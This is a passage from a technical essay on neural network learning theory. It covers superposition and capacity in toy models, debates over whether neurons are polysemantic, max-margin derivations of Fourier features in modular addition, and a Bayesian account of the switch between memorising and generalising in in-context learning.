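Dropping a feature does harm whenever that feature is active, but sharing does harm only when both features are active, so sharing is better for rare features. If the two features are equally important, sharing is the best of the three arrangements when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, sharing is best unless one feature is more than 17.5 times as important as the other.

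Sharing also depends on the ReLU. When only x₁ is active, the reading for x₂ is negative, and the ReLU changes it to zero, which is correct. Elhage and colleagues explain that without the ReLU, a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" reports training ten networks for each combination of importance and frequency and finding the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries. Networks of width two, given five features of different importance, kept only the two most important when the features were dense. When each feature was active 20% of the time, they stored the top four as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 10%, they stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

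### The price of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived a general rule for dividing the budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i. The capacity is 1 if the feature has a dimension to itself, and 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair. All the capacities together can't exceed the width.

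At the optimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every partly represented feature. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by moving capacity from a feature where it helps less to one where it helps more. The marginal benefit may be higher for a fully represented feature, because no feature can use more than one dimension, and lower for a feature the network doesn't represent.

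The common saving acts as a penalty per unit of capacity. A hard limit on width and a suitable penalty can select the same solution, as with Gershman and colleagues' time limit and penalty per second. A theorist can calculate the penalty on capacity from the width and the features, so it isn't a fitted parameter.

Scherlis and colleagues solved one case exactly. The target is Σvᵢxᵢ², where the inputs xᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network adds up the results and a constant. The best capacities are

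Cᵢ = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)]·(vᵢ/λ) − 2/(k − 3),

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. Here k is the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large for inputs that are usually zero, and λ is whatever number makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. This formula applies when k is above 3.

Suppose there are two neurons and four features with importances of 6, 3, 2 and 0.5. Each input is active 20% of the time, and its values when active are uniformly distributed around zero, so k = 9. The formula becomes (4vᵢ/λ − 1)/3, and λ must be 4.

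| Feature | Importance | Capacity | Loss saved per unit of capacity, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 72 |
| B | 3 | 2/3 | 32 |
| C | 2 | 1/3 | 32 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |

One neuron computes 6x_A² exactly. The other computes (1.63x_B + 1.15x_C)², which equals 2.67x_B² + 1.33x_C² + 3.77x_Bx_C. The correct contribution is 3x_B² + 2x_C², so the network gives both squares too little weight and adds an unwanted x_Bx_C term. Even so, its expected squared error is 20.7, compared with 34 if the second neuron represented B alone.

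With normally distributed inputs, k is 3, and the best network uses one neuron each for A and B and does not represent C. Whenever k is below 3, a feature gains more from a little extra capacity the more it already has, so each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. For inputs like those in the example, k is below 3 when they are active more than 60% of the time.

The equal-savings rule doesn't depend on this particular definition of capacity, but it assumes that more capacity never raises the loss and that every division of the budget is achievable with some setting of the weights. Capacity changes less smoothly in Elhage and colleagues' networks, where features often stay at almost exactly half a dimension over a wide range of importances and frequencies. Gradient descent also didn't move easily between arrangements. For one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks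 at each setting and showed only the one with the lowest loss, so these results describe the architecture's optimum better than they describe a typical trained network.

### What individual neurons respond to

The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer's layers add to at each position. If we rotated all the directions in the stream and adjusted the weights to match, the network would behave the same, so a single number in the stream need not mean anything. By contrast, each neuron in the feed-forward networks applies its own nonlinear function, so it makes sense to investigate what a particular neuron responds to.

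Elhage and colleagues' toy model predicts that individual neurons will respond to several unrelated features if useful features are rare and outnumber the neurons. They trained networks with ten features and five neurons, applying a ReLU to each neuron. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and every neuron responded to several features.

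Early studies of real networks seemed to confirm this. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

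Several studies from 2026 challenge that view of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata argued further, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in the image classifier. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

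Counting the poles separately also makes these figures weaker evidence against superposition. In the toy model with a width of one, the best network stores two unrelated features as x₁ − x₂. Cammarata's method would count this as two poles with one feature each, even though the features share a dimension.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron promotes the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. This neuron's inputs mix religion with computer security, but its output is the same in both cases. Older studies that looked only at inputs could therefore have overestimated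 how mixed neurons are.

### Do clean neurons contradict the allocation account?

The findings don't affect the calculations for the toy models, and they leave open whether features share dimensions in the residual stream. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, which is different from a single neuron having several meanings. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more.

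Neurons that each represent a single feature may even make features more likely to share dimensions in the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds its activation times one fixed direction to the stream. A transformer with 60 layers and four neurons per stream dimension in each layer has 240 neurons per dimension in total. If most of them represent different features, their directions can't all be perpendicular, although later layers could reuse some of the space by erasing what earlier ones wrote.

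This sharing should also affect the weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that if many features pass through a narrow stream, some features that never occur together will have strong connections that serve no purpose. Researchers had already seen many connections in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, but they hadn't shown that interference caused them.

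*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This is consistent with superposition, which the toy models favour precisely when few features are active at once. The proportion of neurons a model needs also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest only 21.5%, although the largest still kept about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

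The prediction about neurons has less support. If neurons respond to single features only because the network has enough neurons, then those in a smaller network should mix unrelated features. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones. One neuron in a smaller version might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This is evidence against applying the toy model's assumption of independent features to real neurons, though it comes from an informal essay about one family of image networks.

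A small network's car neuron can still count as shared between features, depending on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. By that definition, specific cars are features, so the small network's car neuron represents several features at once. The toy models of independent features have no related features to group. When Elhage and colleagues instead trained networks of width two on three pairs of features, with the features in each pair always appearing together, the networks began to merge pairs into single features once the features were active more than about 5% of the time. By 25%, all three pairs had merged. This resembles the car neuron only loosely, since different kinds of car need not appear in the same picture.

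The experimenters chose the features in all these toy models, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model or knows how important each one is. It isn't certain that each feature corresponds to a direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Without an independent list of features, a theorist can attribute mixed neurons to too little width and clean neurons to enough width, so the allocation account predicts neither.

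## Deriving the learned algorithm from the largest margin

For a few algebraic tasks, a theorist can derive a network's features from the task and a limit on the overall size of the weights, without starting from a list of features. The best-studied example is modular addition, where a network must add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. If p is 5, the answer to 3 + 4 is 2, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

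### Adding numbers with waves

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer had learned this task. It placed each number at an angle on a circle and added two numbers by adding their angles. The method relies on the identity

(a + b) mod p = the c that maximises cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where c runs over the possible answers from 0 to p − 1. The whole number k is a frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. If p is an odd prime, the identity holds for every k from 1 to (p − 1)/2. Here are the cosines for 3 + 4 when p is 5.

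| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but two wrong answers score fairly close to it. Adding the frequencies puts all the wrong answers equally far below the right one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Nanda's team found three to eight frequencies and confirmed their explanation by disabling parts of the network.

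This explains how the transformer adds, but not why it adds this way. A network could instead store the answer to every possible sum. Both methods get every sum right, and scaling up the scores brings either method's log loss as close to zero as we like. The capacity gap is therefore zero, and the loss alone doesn't favour either method.

### Weight norm as the resource

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the wave method from a limit on weight norm. They studied a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds

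(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the score for answer c. Here u, v and w are lists of p weights, one for each number. Doubling every weight multiplies all the scores by eight.

A network's margin on one example is its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. Its margin on a dataset is its smallest margin on any example. Since scaling up the weights can enlarge these margins, theorists compare normalised margins, calculated after rescaling the weights to a norm of 1. From here on, "margin" means the normalised margin.

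In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) added to the log loss a penalty of λ times a power of the weight norm. They proved that as λ shrinks towards zero, the margin of the weights that minimise this total approaches the largest margin the architecture allows. The result requires that some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, and that multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies all the scores by a fixed power of that factor.

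The reason is that a small penalty allows large weights, and when the weights are large, the log loss depends almost entirely on the smallest gap, g, shrinking roughly as e^(−g). Suppose two of Morwani and colleagues' networks have margins of 1 and 0.7. Tripling their weights multiplies their smallest gaps by 27, to 27 and 18.9, so the second network's loss is about 3,300 times the first's.

The limited resource here is therefore the total weight norm, and the optimal network gives the right answer the largest lead possible for a given norm.

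### A certificate for every optimal network

Morwani and colleagues treat the search for the largest margin as a game. One player chooses weights with a norm of 1. An opponent chooses how often each example comes up, trying to make the average gap small. If neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, the weights have the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues look for such a pair of choices in three steps.

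1. Guess the opponent's choice. In modular addition every pair of numbers plays the same role, so the natural guess is that all pairs come up equally often.
2. Find the best single neurons for that distribution. To judge neurons separately, measure the right answer's lead over the average wrong answer instead of the highest one. This lead is just the sum of the neurons' contributions, and it is never smaller than the true gap.
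3. Combine these neurons into a network that gives every example the same gap and every wrong answer the same score. The average wrong score is then also the highest, and the opponent can't gain by favouring some examples.

The pair then acts as a certificate for all optimal networks. Any network with the same margin must also do as well as possible against the opponent's distribution, so it can contain only the same kind of neuron.

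The third step depends on an unusual norm. Morwani and colleagues take the length of each neuron's list of weights, cube it, add up the cubes, and take the cube root. A neuron's scores also grow as the cube of this length, so replacing the neuron with two copies that each produce half its scores changes neither the total scores nor the norm. The theorist can therefore divide the budget freely among neurons. With the usual sum of squares, the two copies would have a total 26% larger than the original neuron's.

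### One frequency per neuron, every frequency in the network

Any list of p weights is a sum of waves of different frequencies, plus a constant. Expanding a neuron's square gives u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The squared terms don't help on average, because neither a nor b alone gives any information about the sum. The remaining term gives the right answer an average lead proportional to

Σₖ Uₖ · Vₖ · Wₖ · cos(phase of u + phase of v − phase of w),

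where Uₖ, Vₖ and Wₖ are the strengths of frequency k in the three lists, and each phase is how far the wave is shifted at that frequency. Phases don't affect the norm, so the best neuron makes the cosine 1. Each term then multiplies three strengths, while the budget depends on their squares, so it pays to concentrate. Spreading the same budget evenly over two frequencies would reduce the lead by 29%. The best neuron therefore has a single frequency, equally strong in u, v and w.

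The network as a whole gets a larger margin by spreading the budget across frequencies instead. In the example with p = 5, putting the whole budget on frequency 1 gives the right answer a lead of 0.69 over two wrong answers and 1.81 over the other two. Dividing it equally between the two frequencies gives a lead of 1.25 over all four. The average lead is 1.25 in both cases, but the margin depends on the smallest lead.

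The theorem applies when the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the dataset contains all p² pairs. The largest margin is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)). In every network that reaches this margin, each active neuron uses exactly one frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The required width comes from the construction in the third step. Trigonometry turns cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) into four products of sines and cosines, and two neurons can compute each product because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. That makes eight neurons for each frequency, or 16 in total for p = 5. (Morwani and colleagues give the wrong answers a total score of 0 instead of −1/2, but the proof needs only that they are equal.)

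Morwani and colleagues also construct a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair of numbers. Even after the weights within each neuron are balanced, the table's margin is about half the maximum for p = 5 and a sixth for p = 71. The table computes the same sums as the learned algorithm, so the two are the same at Marr's computational level, but they differ in the margin they achieve under the limit on weight norm.

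### Comparison with trained networks

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71. With quadratic neurons and the special norm, the margin approached the theoretical maximum of about 0.00046. Almost all the strength of each neuron's input weights was in one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. With ReLU neurons and the usual sum of squares, the strongest frequency typically had about 90% of the power.

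The evidence that the margin decides the features varies in strength. The absence of a lookup table is weak evidence, because the table needs 10,082 neurons when p is 71 and the network had only 500. The presence of every frequency is also weak evidence. If each of the 500 neurons were assigned one of the 35 frequencies at random, at least one frequency would be missing in only about one run in 56,000. The match to the predicted margin is more convincing, because it requires the right balance between frequencies, and the theorists calculated the predicted margin from p alone.

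The same method works for other tasks. In sparse parity, the inputs are n numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The largest-margin network gives the irrelevant inputs zero weight and the relevant ones weights of equal size. A network trained on ten inputs, four of them relevant, approached the predicted margin. When the task is to combine two shuffles of five cups, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. These are basic ways of writing shuffles as matrices so that combining shuffles becomes multiplying matrices. Each neuron uses one representation, and all but the trivial one appear in the network. For some other groups of operations, only some of the nontrivial ones appear.

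*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers, for which 2^(2k−1) · (p − 1)/2 neurons are enough. Its experiment with four numbers modulo 47 used exactly that many, 2,944. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, used the same approach to study whether networks can tell if two inputs are the same. The predicted features appeared only with training settings that let the features change substantially, and with other settings the networks needed far more training examples.

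### An explanation from early training

Other researchers explain the waves by how training starts rather than where it ends. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a lottery within each neuron, in which all frequencies start with small random strengths and grow at the same time. The frequency that starts strongest, with its phases best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives similar equations from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that waves matter.

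The two kinds of explanation share much of their mathematics. When the weights are small, the network gives every answer about the same probability, so gradient descent increases the right answer's lead over the average answer. Morwani and colleagues maximise the same quantity when they look for the best single neuron. Both explanations therefore predict one frequency per neuron, just as Becker's irrational shoppers buy less when prices rise, as rational shoppers do. Only the lottery predicts which frequency a particular neuron will have. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also predicts that frequencies appear in steps during training. The largest margin can't explain this because it describes only the final network.

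### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of quadratic neurons seems fairly harmless, even though few practical networks use them. He et al. trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found that each neuron used one frequency and the network as a whole used all 11. Replacing ReLU with squaring after training kept accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with cubing reduced accuracy to about 4%, the level of chance.

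Other details of the architecture matter more. The networks of He and colleagues use the same weights for both inputs, whereas the theorem allows different ones. They calculate that with quadratic neurons, this sharing adds false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the right one. So for 3 + 4 modulo 5, the wrong answers 1 and 3 would get higher scores. With the sine activations studied in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025), two neurons are enough to add exactly. Wei's theorem doesn't apply to these sine networks, because scaling the weights inside a sine doesn't scale the scores.

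The choice of norm is harder to justify. Morwani and colleagues chose theirs because it makes the proof work, and He and colleagues call it non-standard. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, analysed the same quadratic network but treated the size of the largest weight as the limited resource, because the popular training method Adam implicitly limits it. They wanted to explain how networks generalise, not which features the networks learn. Under a cap on each weight, a cosine would no longer be the best single neuron. The neuron's average lead changes in proportion to any one weight, so pushing every weight to its positive or negative cap would be better. Yet He and colleagues, who used a version of Adam, found weights that fitted cosines almost perfectly, so a cap on the largest weight doesn't seem to explain those features.

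The theorem also assumes that the network trains on every possible sum, so it doesn't explain how a network gets new sums right. Networks trained on only some of the sums often show grokking, in which they fit the training data long before they get other sums right. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) proposed a minimal network for studying this, and Morwani and colleagues' construction is a special case of its solutions. When He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs, it at first got only those pairs and their mirror images right. The weight penalty then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose.

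Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network whose features stay close to their random starting point must be trained on a fixed fraction of all p² sums to generalise. If the network instead fits its training data with a large margin relative to its largest weight, roughly p^(5/3) sums are enough, a fraction of the total that shrinks as p grows.

The derivation also assumes a vanishing penalty and training to the end, which are hard to satisfy together. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) cites a result that networks with large starting weights take time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty, to begin moving towards the largest margin, so halving the penalty would double the wait. Morwani and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0001, and they doubled the learning rate ten times because the gradients become extremely small late in training.

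The size of the penalty can also change what the network learns. Wang and colleagues gave 10% of their training pairs random labels. With no penalty, the network fitted all the training labels but got no held-out sums right. With a penalty of 0.0001, it was nearly perfect on both the training labels and the held-out sums. At 0.0005, it still generalised but no longer fitted the random labels, and at 0.001 training failed. The largest-margin network fits every label, so the theorem can't describe the network trained with a penalty of 0.0005.

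Networks can also generalise long before their features match the theory. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 ReLU networks on addition modulo 31, using updates of a fixed size. They tracked how much of the variation in the hidden neurons depended only on a + b. During one stretch of training, this share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and accuracy on held-out sums rose from zero to above 90%, while the training loss changed by less than 8%. In Morwani and colleagues' largest-margin network, the share is 0.4. That network has quadratic neurons rather than ReLUs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests accurate addition doesn't require the largest margin.

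### Deeper networks and a common algorithm

The clearest mismatch with the theorem appears when the architecture changes. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number use all the frequencies, as the theorem predicts. Networks with another layer or a trainable embedding used only a few, and the number grew roughly as the logarithm of p. This fits Nanda's transformer, which had a trainable embedding.

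McCracken and colleagues proved that a few frequencies can give the right answer a reasonable lead over the others. For p = 59, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of making that lead 10% of the right answer's score. Using all 29 would make it 102%. The researchers say they don't know why the number of frequencies drops. With an embedding, each extra frequency may require more weight norm, but testing this would mean deriving the largest margin for the new architecture.

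They also argue that all these networks share one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one candidate that appears in every set.

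In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) defended this view against earlier evidence that transformers with different kinds of attention learn different algorithms. They examined the neurons for a single frequency in two of the original transformers, one of each kind. In both, more than 99% of the variation before the activation function lay in a flat disc. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, the variation formed a torus, a ring-shaped surface, here in four dimensions. The disc is a projection of this torus.

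Predicting a shared algorithm at this level is a weaker claim than Morwani and colleagues' theorem. The prediction allows any suitable handful of frequencies and many ways of combining them, while the theorem specifies the shape of every neuron's weights and the exact margin.

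## The trade-off between loss and complexity in in-context learning

Transformers trained on a limited number of tasks often first learn a method that works on new tasks, then switch to one that works only on the tasks they trained on. The largest-margin theorem can't explain such a switch. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, uses rational analysis to explain it as a changing balance between low loss and simplicity.

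### Learning to generalise, then forgetting how

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression with eight slopes and up to 16 examples per sequence. Each task was a set of slopes from a fixed list. The Bayes-optimal predictor for this data uses the list, weighting each task by how well it fits the examples so far. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched this predictor and did badly on tasks outside the list. Longer lists made them more like ridge regression, which allows for any slopes. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training brought them even closer to ridge regression. They then solved new tasks about as well as possible, but had a higher training loss than the Bayes-optimal predictor.

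The ability to generalise can also fade. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used data that a transformer could predict either from the examples in its input or from information stored in its weights. The transformer first learned in context, then came to rely on recall from its weights instead, while the training loss kept falling.

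Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, saw both effects in one set of experiments. For transformers trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. Transformers trained on 362 or more tasks approached ridge regression and stayed there. A preference for simple solutions could explain why a transformer generalises at first, and a preference for low training loss could explain why it later stops, but neither could explain both.

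### Three problems and two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of problem, using lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks.

- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with its own mix of 8, 12 or 16 types of ball. The transformer sees some draws and predicts the next.
- **Linear regression.** Each task is a set of slopes, as in the experiments by Raventós and colleagues.
- **Classification.** Each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The transformer sees noisy copies of several items with their labels, then has to label another noisy copy of one of them.

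They compared the transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every task is on the training list. The generalising predictor assumes only that tasks come from the distribution from which the experimenters drew the list. In the earlier example, the memorising predictor for a list of urns A and B averages over both urns and gives red a probability of 0.68 after the draws red, red, blue. If all proportions of red were equally likely when the experimenters made the list, the generalising predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count and gives red a probability of 3/5. Its expected log loss on the next draw from the training urns is 0.924 bits, compared with 0.904 for the memorising predictor.

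In classification, the memorising predictor ignores the labelled examples and compares the new copy with the items on the list. The generalising predictor copies the labels of similar items in the input.

For each problem, the researchers mapped how close the transformer was to each predictor, with training time on one axis and the number of tasks on the other. In each map, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor in one region and like the generalising predictor in another, with a band between the two.

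### Deriving the odds

Wurgaft and colleagues model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The weight on the memorising predictor is the posterior probability that an idealised learner would give it after the same training. They derive this weight by assuming that loss falls as a power law and that networks favour simple solutions.

1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the memorising predictor are its prior log-odds plus the logarithm of how much better it predicts the training data.
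2. Let ΔL be the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. After N training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner would have added N·ΔL to the log-odds.
3. A network learns less from each example. If its loss exceeds its final level by A/N^α after N steps, the total excess over training grows as N^(1−α). The researchers therefore replace N with an effective number of examples, γN^(1−α).
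4. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β adjusts how strongly complexity counts against it.

Together these give

log-odds = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β),

where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The first term grows during training, while the second is a fixed complexity penalty. The third step is only approximate. In the derivation, γ depends on the predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with the number of tasks, but the researchers treat it as a constant.

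In this example with invented numbers, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and γ is 1. The generalising program takes 10,000 bits, and the memorising program takes 160,000 because it includes the list of tasks. The loss difference ΔL is 0.03.

| Training steps | Loss term | Complexity penalty | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 0.02 |
| 53,400 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.50 |
| 160,000 | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.99 |

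The crossover comes at about 53,400 steps. If the number of tasks doubles, the list takes up twice as many bits, and the loss difference might halve because a longer list is more like the full distribution. The crossover would then move to about 395,000 steps, more than seven times as late.

### How well the equation fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ separately for each of 72 maps, which had different network widths, input lengths and numbers of dimensions. Each map covered 11 training runs. They fitted the values to the transformers' predictions at 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing.

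| Problem | Match with the transformers' predictions (mean) | Correlation between the calculated weight and the transformer's relative closeness to the memorising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column is the stricter test for regression. After many examples, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so even a wrong weight could produce a high R². The researchers did not fit the equation to the measures of closeness. An earlier method fitted a separate weight at every point. It would need more than 900 parameters for many of these maps, and it can't predict new points.

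All three parameters were necessary. Without β, the equation penalised complexity far too heavily, and without α, it predicted that memorising would become dominant too soon.

### New predictions

The equation predicts that a transformer's closeness to the memorising predictor will follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and the urn experiments showed such curves. The equation also predicts that behaviour changes fastest near the crossover. The evidence for this second prediction adds little, because the researchers calculated the rate of change from S-shaped curves they had already fitted, and such curves are always steepest in the middle.

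A more demanding prediction is that the time to the crossover grows faster than the number of tasks. To test it, the researchers trained transformers on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. Most crossovers came when predicted, but the last two were late. Raventós and colleagues had instead measured, for regression tasks, the step at which a transformer was closest to ridge regression. That step came only about 39% later each time the number of tasks doubled, so the superlinear growth may not apply to every stage of the switch.

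The equation also assumes that memorising eventually takes over completely whenever it has the lower loss. But at a constant learning rate, the curves often levelled off before that point. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the learning rate rose over the first 500 steps of training but failed when it rose over the first 5,000.

Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with the width of the feed-forward network. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 would move the crossover from 53,400 steps to about 11,700. Similarly, Raventós and colleagues found that making their smaller transformers wider or deeper raised the number of tasks needed to generalise. If the trend holds, it could help forecast how larger networks behave, but Wurgaft and colleagues tested only three widths (32, 256 and 512). An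 exponential curve that levels off has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit any three points exactly if they fall at a slowing rate.

### What counts as a limit

Wurgaft and colleagues call the power law and the preference for simplicity computational constraints. Both are tendencies that networks often show during learning, not measured limits of an architecture, and their strengths are fitted parameters.

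The memorising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the training tasks, so a transformer that generalises has excess loss on them. In the urn experiments, much of this loss is part of the training gap, because the same architecture memorised 512 urns when it was trained for long enough. The equation therefore describes progress through training rather than the architecture's optimum. If the tendencies of training are treated as constraints, a network can be called rational at every stage, however far it is from that optimum.

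The researchers also chose the two predictors in advance. The choice was principled, since each predictor is optimal for one of the two distributions in the experiment. But a predictor that always gives the average answer is simpler than either, and transformers can resemble it very early in training. The researchers leave out this early period, with a cut-off set by judgement. Raventós and colleagues tried another candidate, a memorising predictor with a blurred list of tasks. Their transformers outperformed it on new tasks, so an imprecise memory of the list can't explain why they generalise.

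### Measuring complexity

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by writing each predictor as a Python program, compressing the code and any stored data with four compression tools, and taking the smallest result. This estimate should capture how complexity grows with the number of tasks, because a list of random numbers hardly compresses in any language. It is a weaker guide to which of two short programs would be easier for a transformer.

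The estimate failed in three classification conditions with 16 dimensions. With few tasks, the two programs had similar compressed sizes and losses, but the transformers strongly tended to memorise. Copying a label from a similar item is apparently harder for a transformer than one would expect from the Python code. The researchers multiplied the generalising program's size by five in these conditions. This improved the fit, but it was another adjustment made after seeing the behaviour.

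Carroll and colleagues measured complexity inside the trained network instead. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, is roughly the number of weights that matter, estimated from how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. They borrowed a formula from Bayesian statistics in which, after n examples, the log-odds of memorising are

n·(loss difference) − (complexity difference)·log n.

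This formula also favours the simpler solution first and the more accurate one later. As expected, the complexity of the memorising transformers rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where temporary generalisation began. But above 32 tasks it stopped rising, perhaps because the transformers had only partly memorised the list. The measure applies only to actual networks, not to ideal predictors, so Carroll and colleagues predicted the order of events but not their timing.

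*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a third approach, prequential coding. This method retrains a model on growing portions of the data and adds up the bits needed to encode each new portion with the model trained so far. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the data with the final model leaves an estimate of that model's description length. Unlike the size of a Python file, this estimate reflects what is easy for a particular architecture and training method to learn.

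*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), by Elmoznino and colleagues, connects prequential coding to next-token prediction. A transformer predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, so its total loss on the sequence is a prequential code length. Training to lower that loss favours transformers that infer accurate and simple models from their input. This is a reason to expect a preference for simplicity in the model inferred from one input, whereas the complexity in Wurgaft and colleagues' equation is that of the predictor stored in the network's weights.

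### Weight norm and program length

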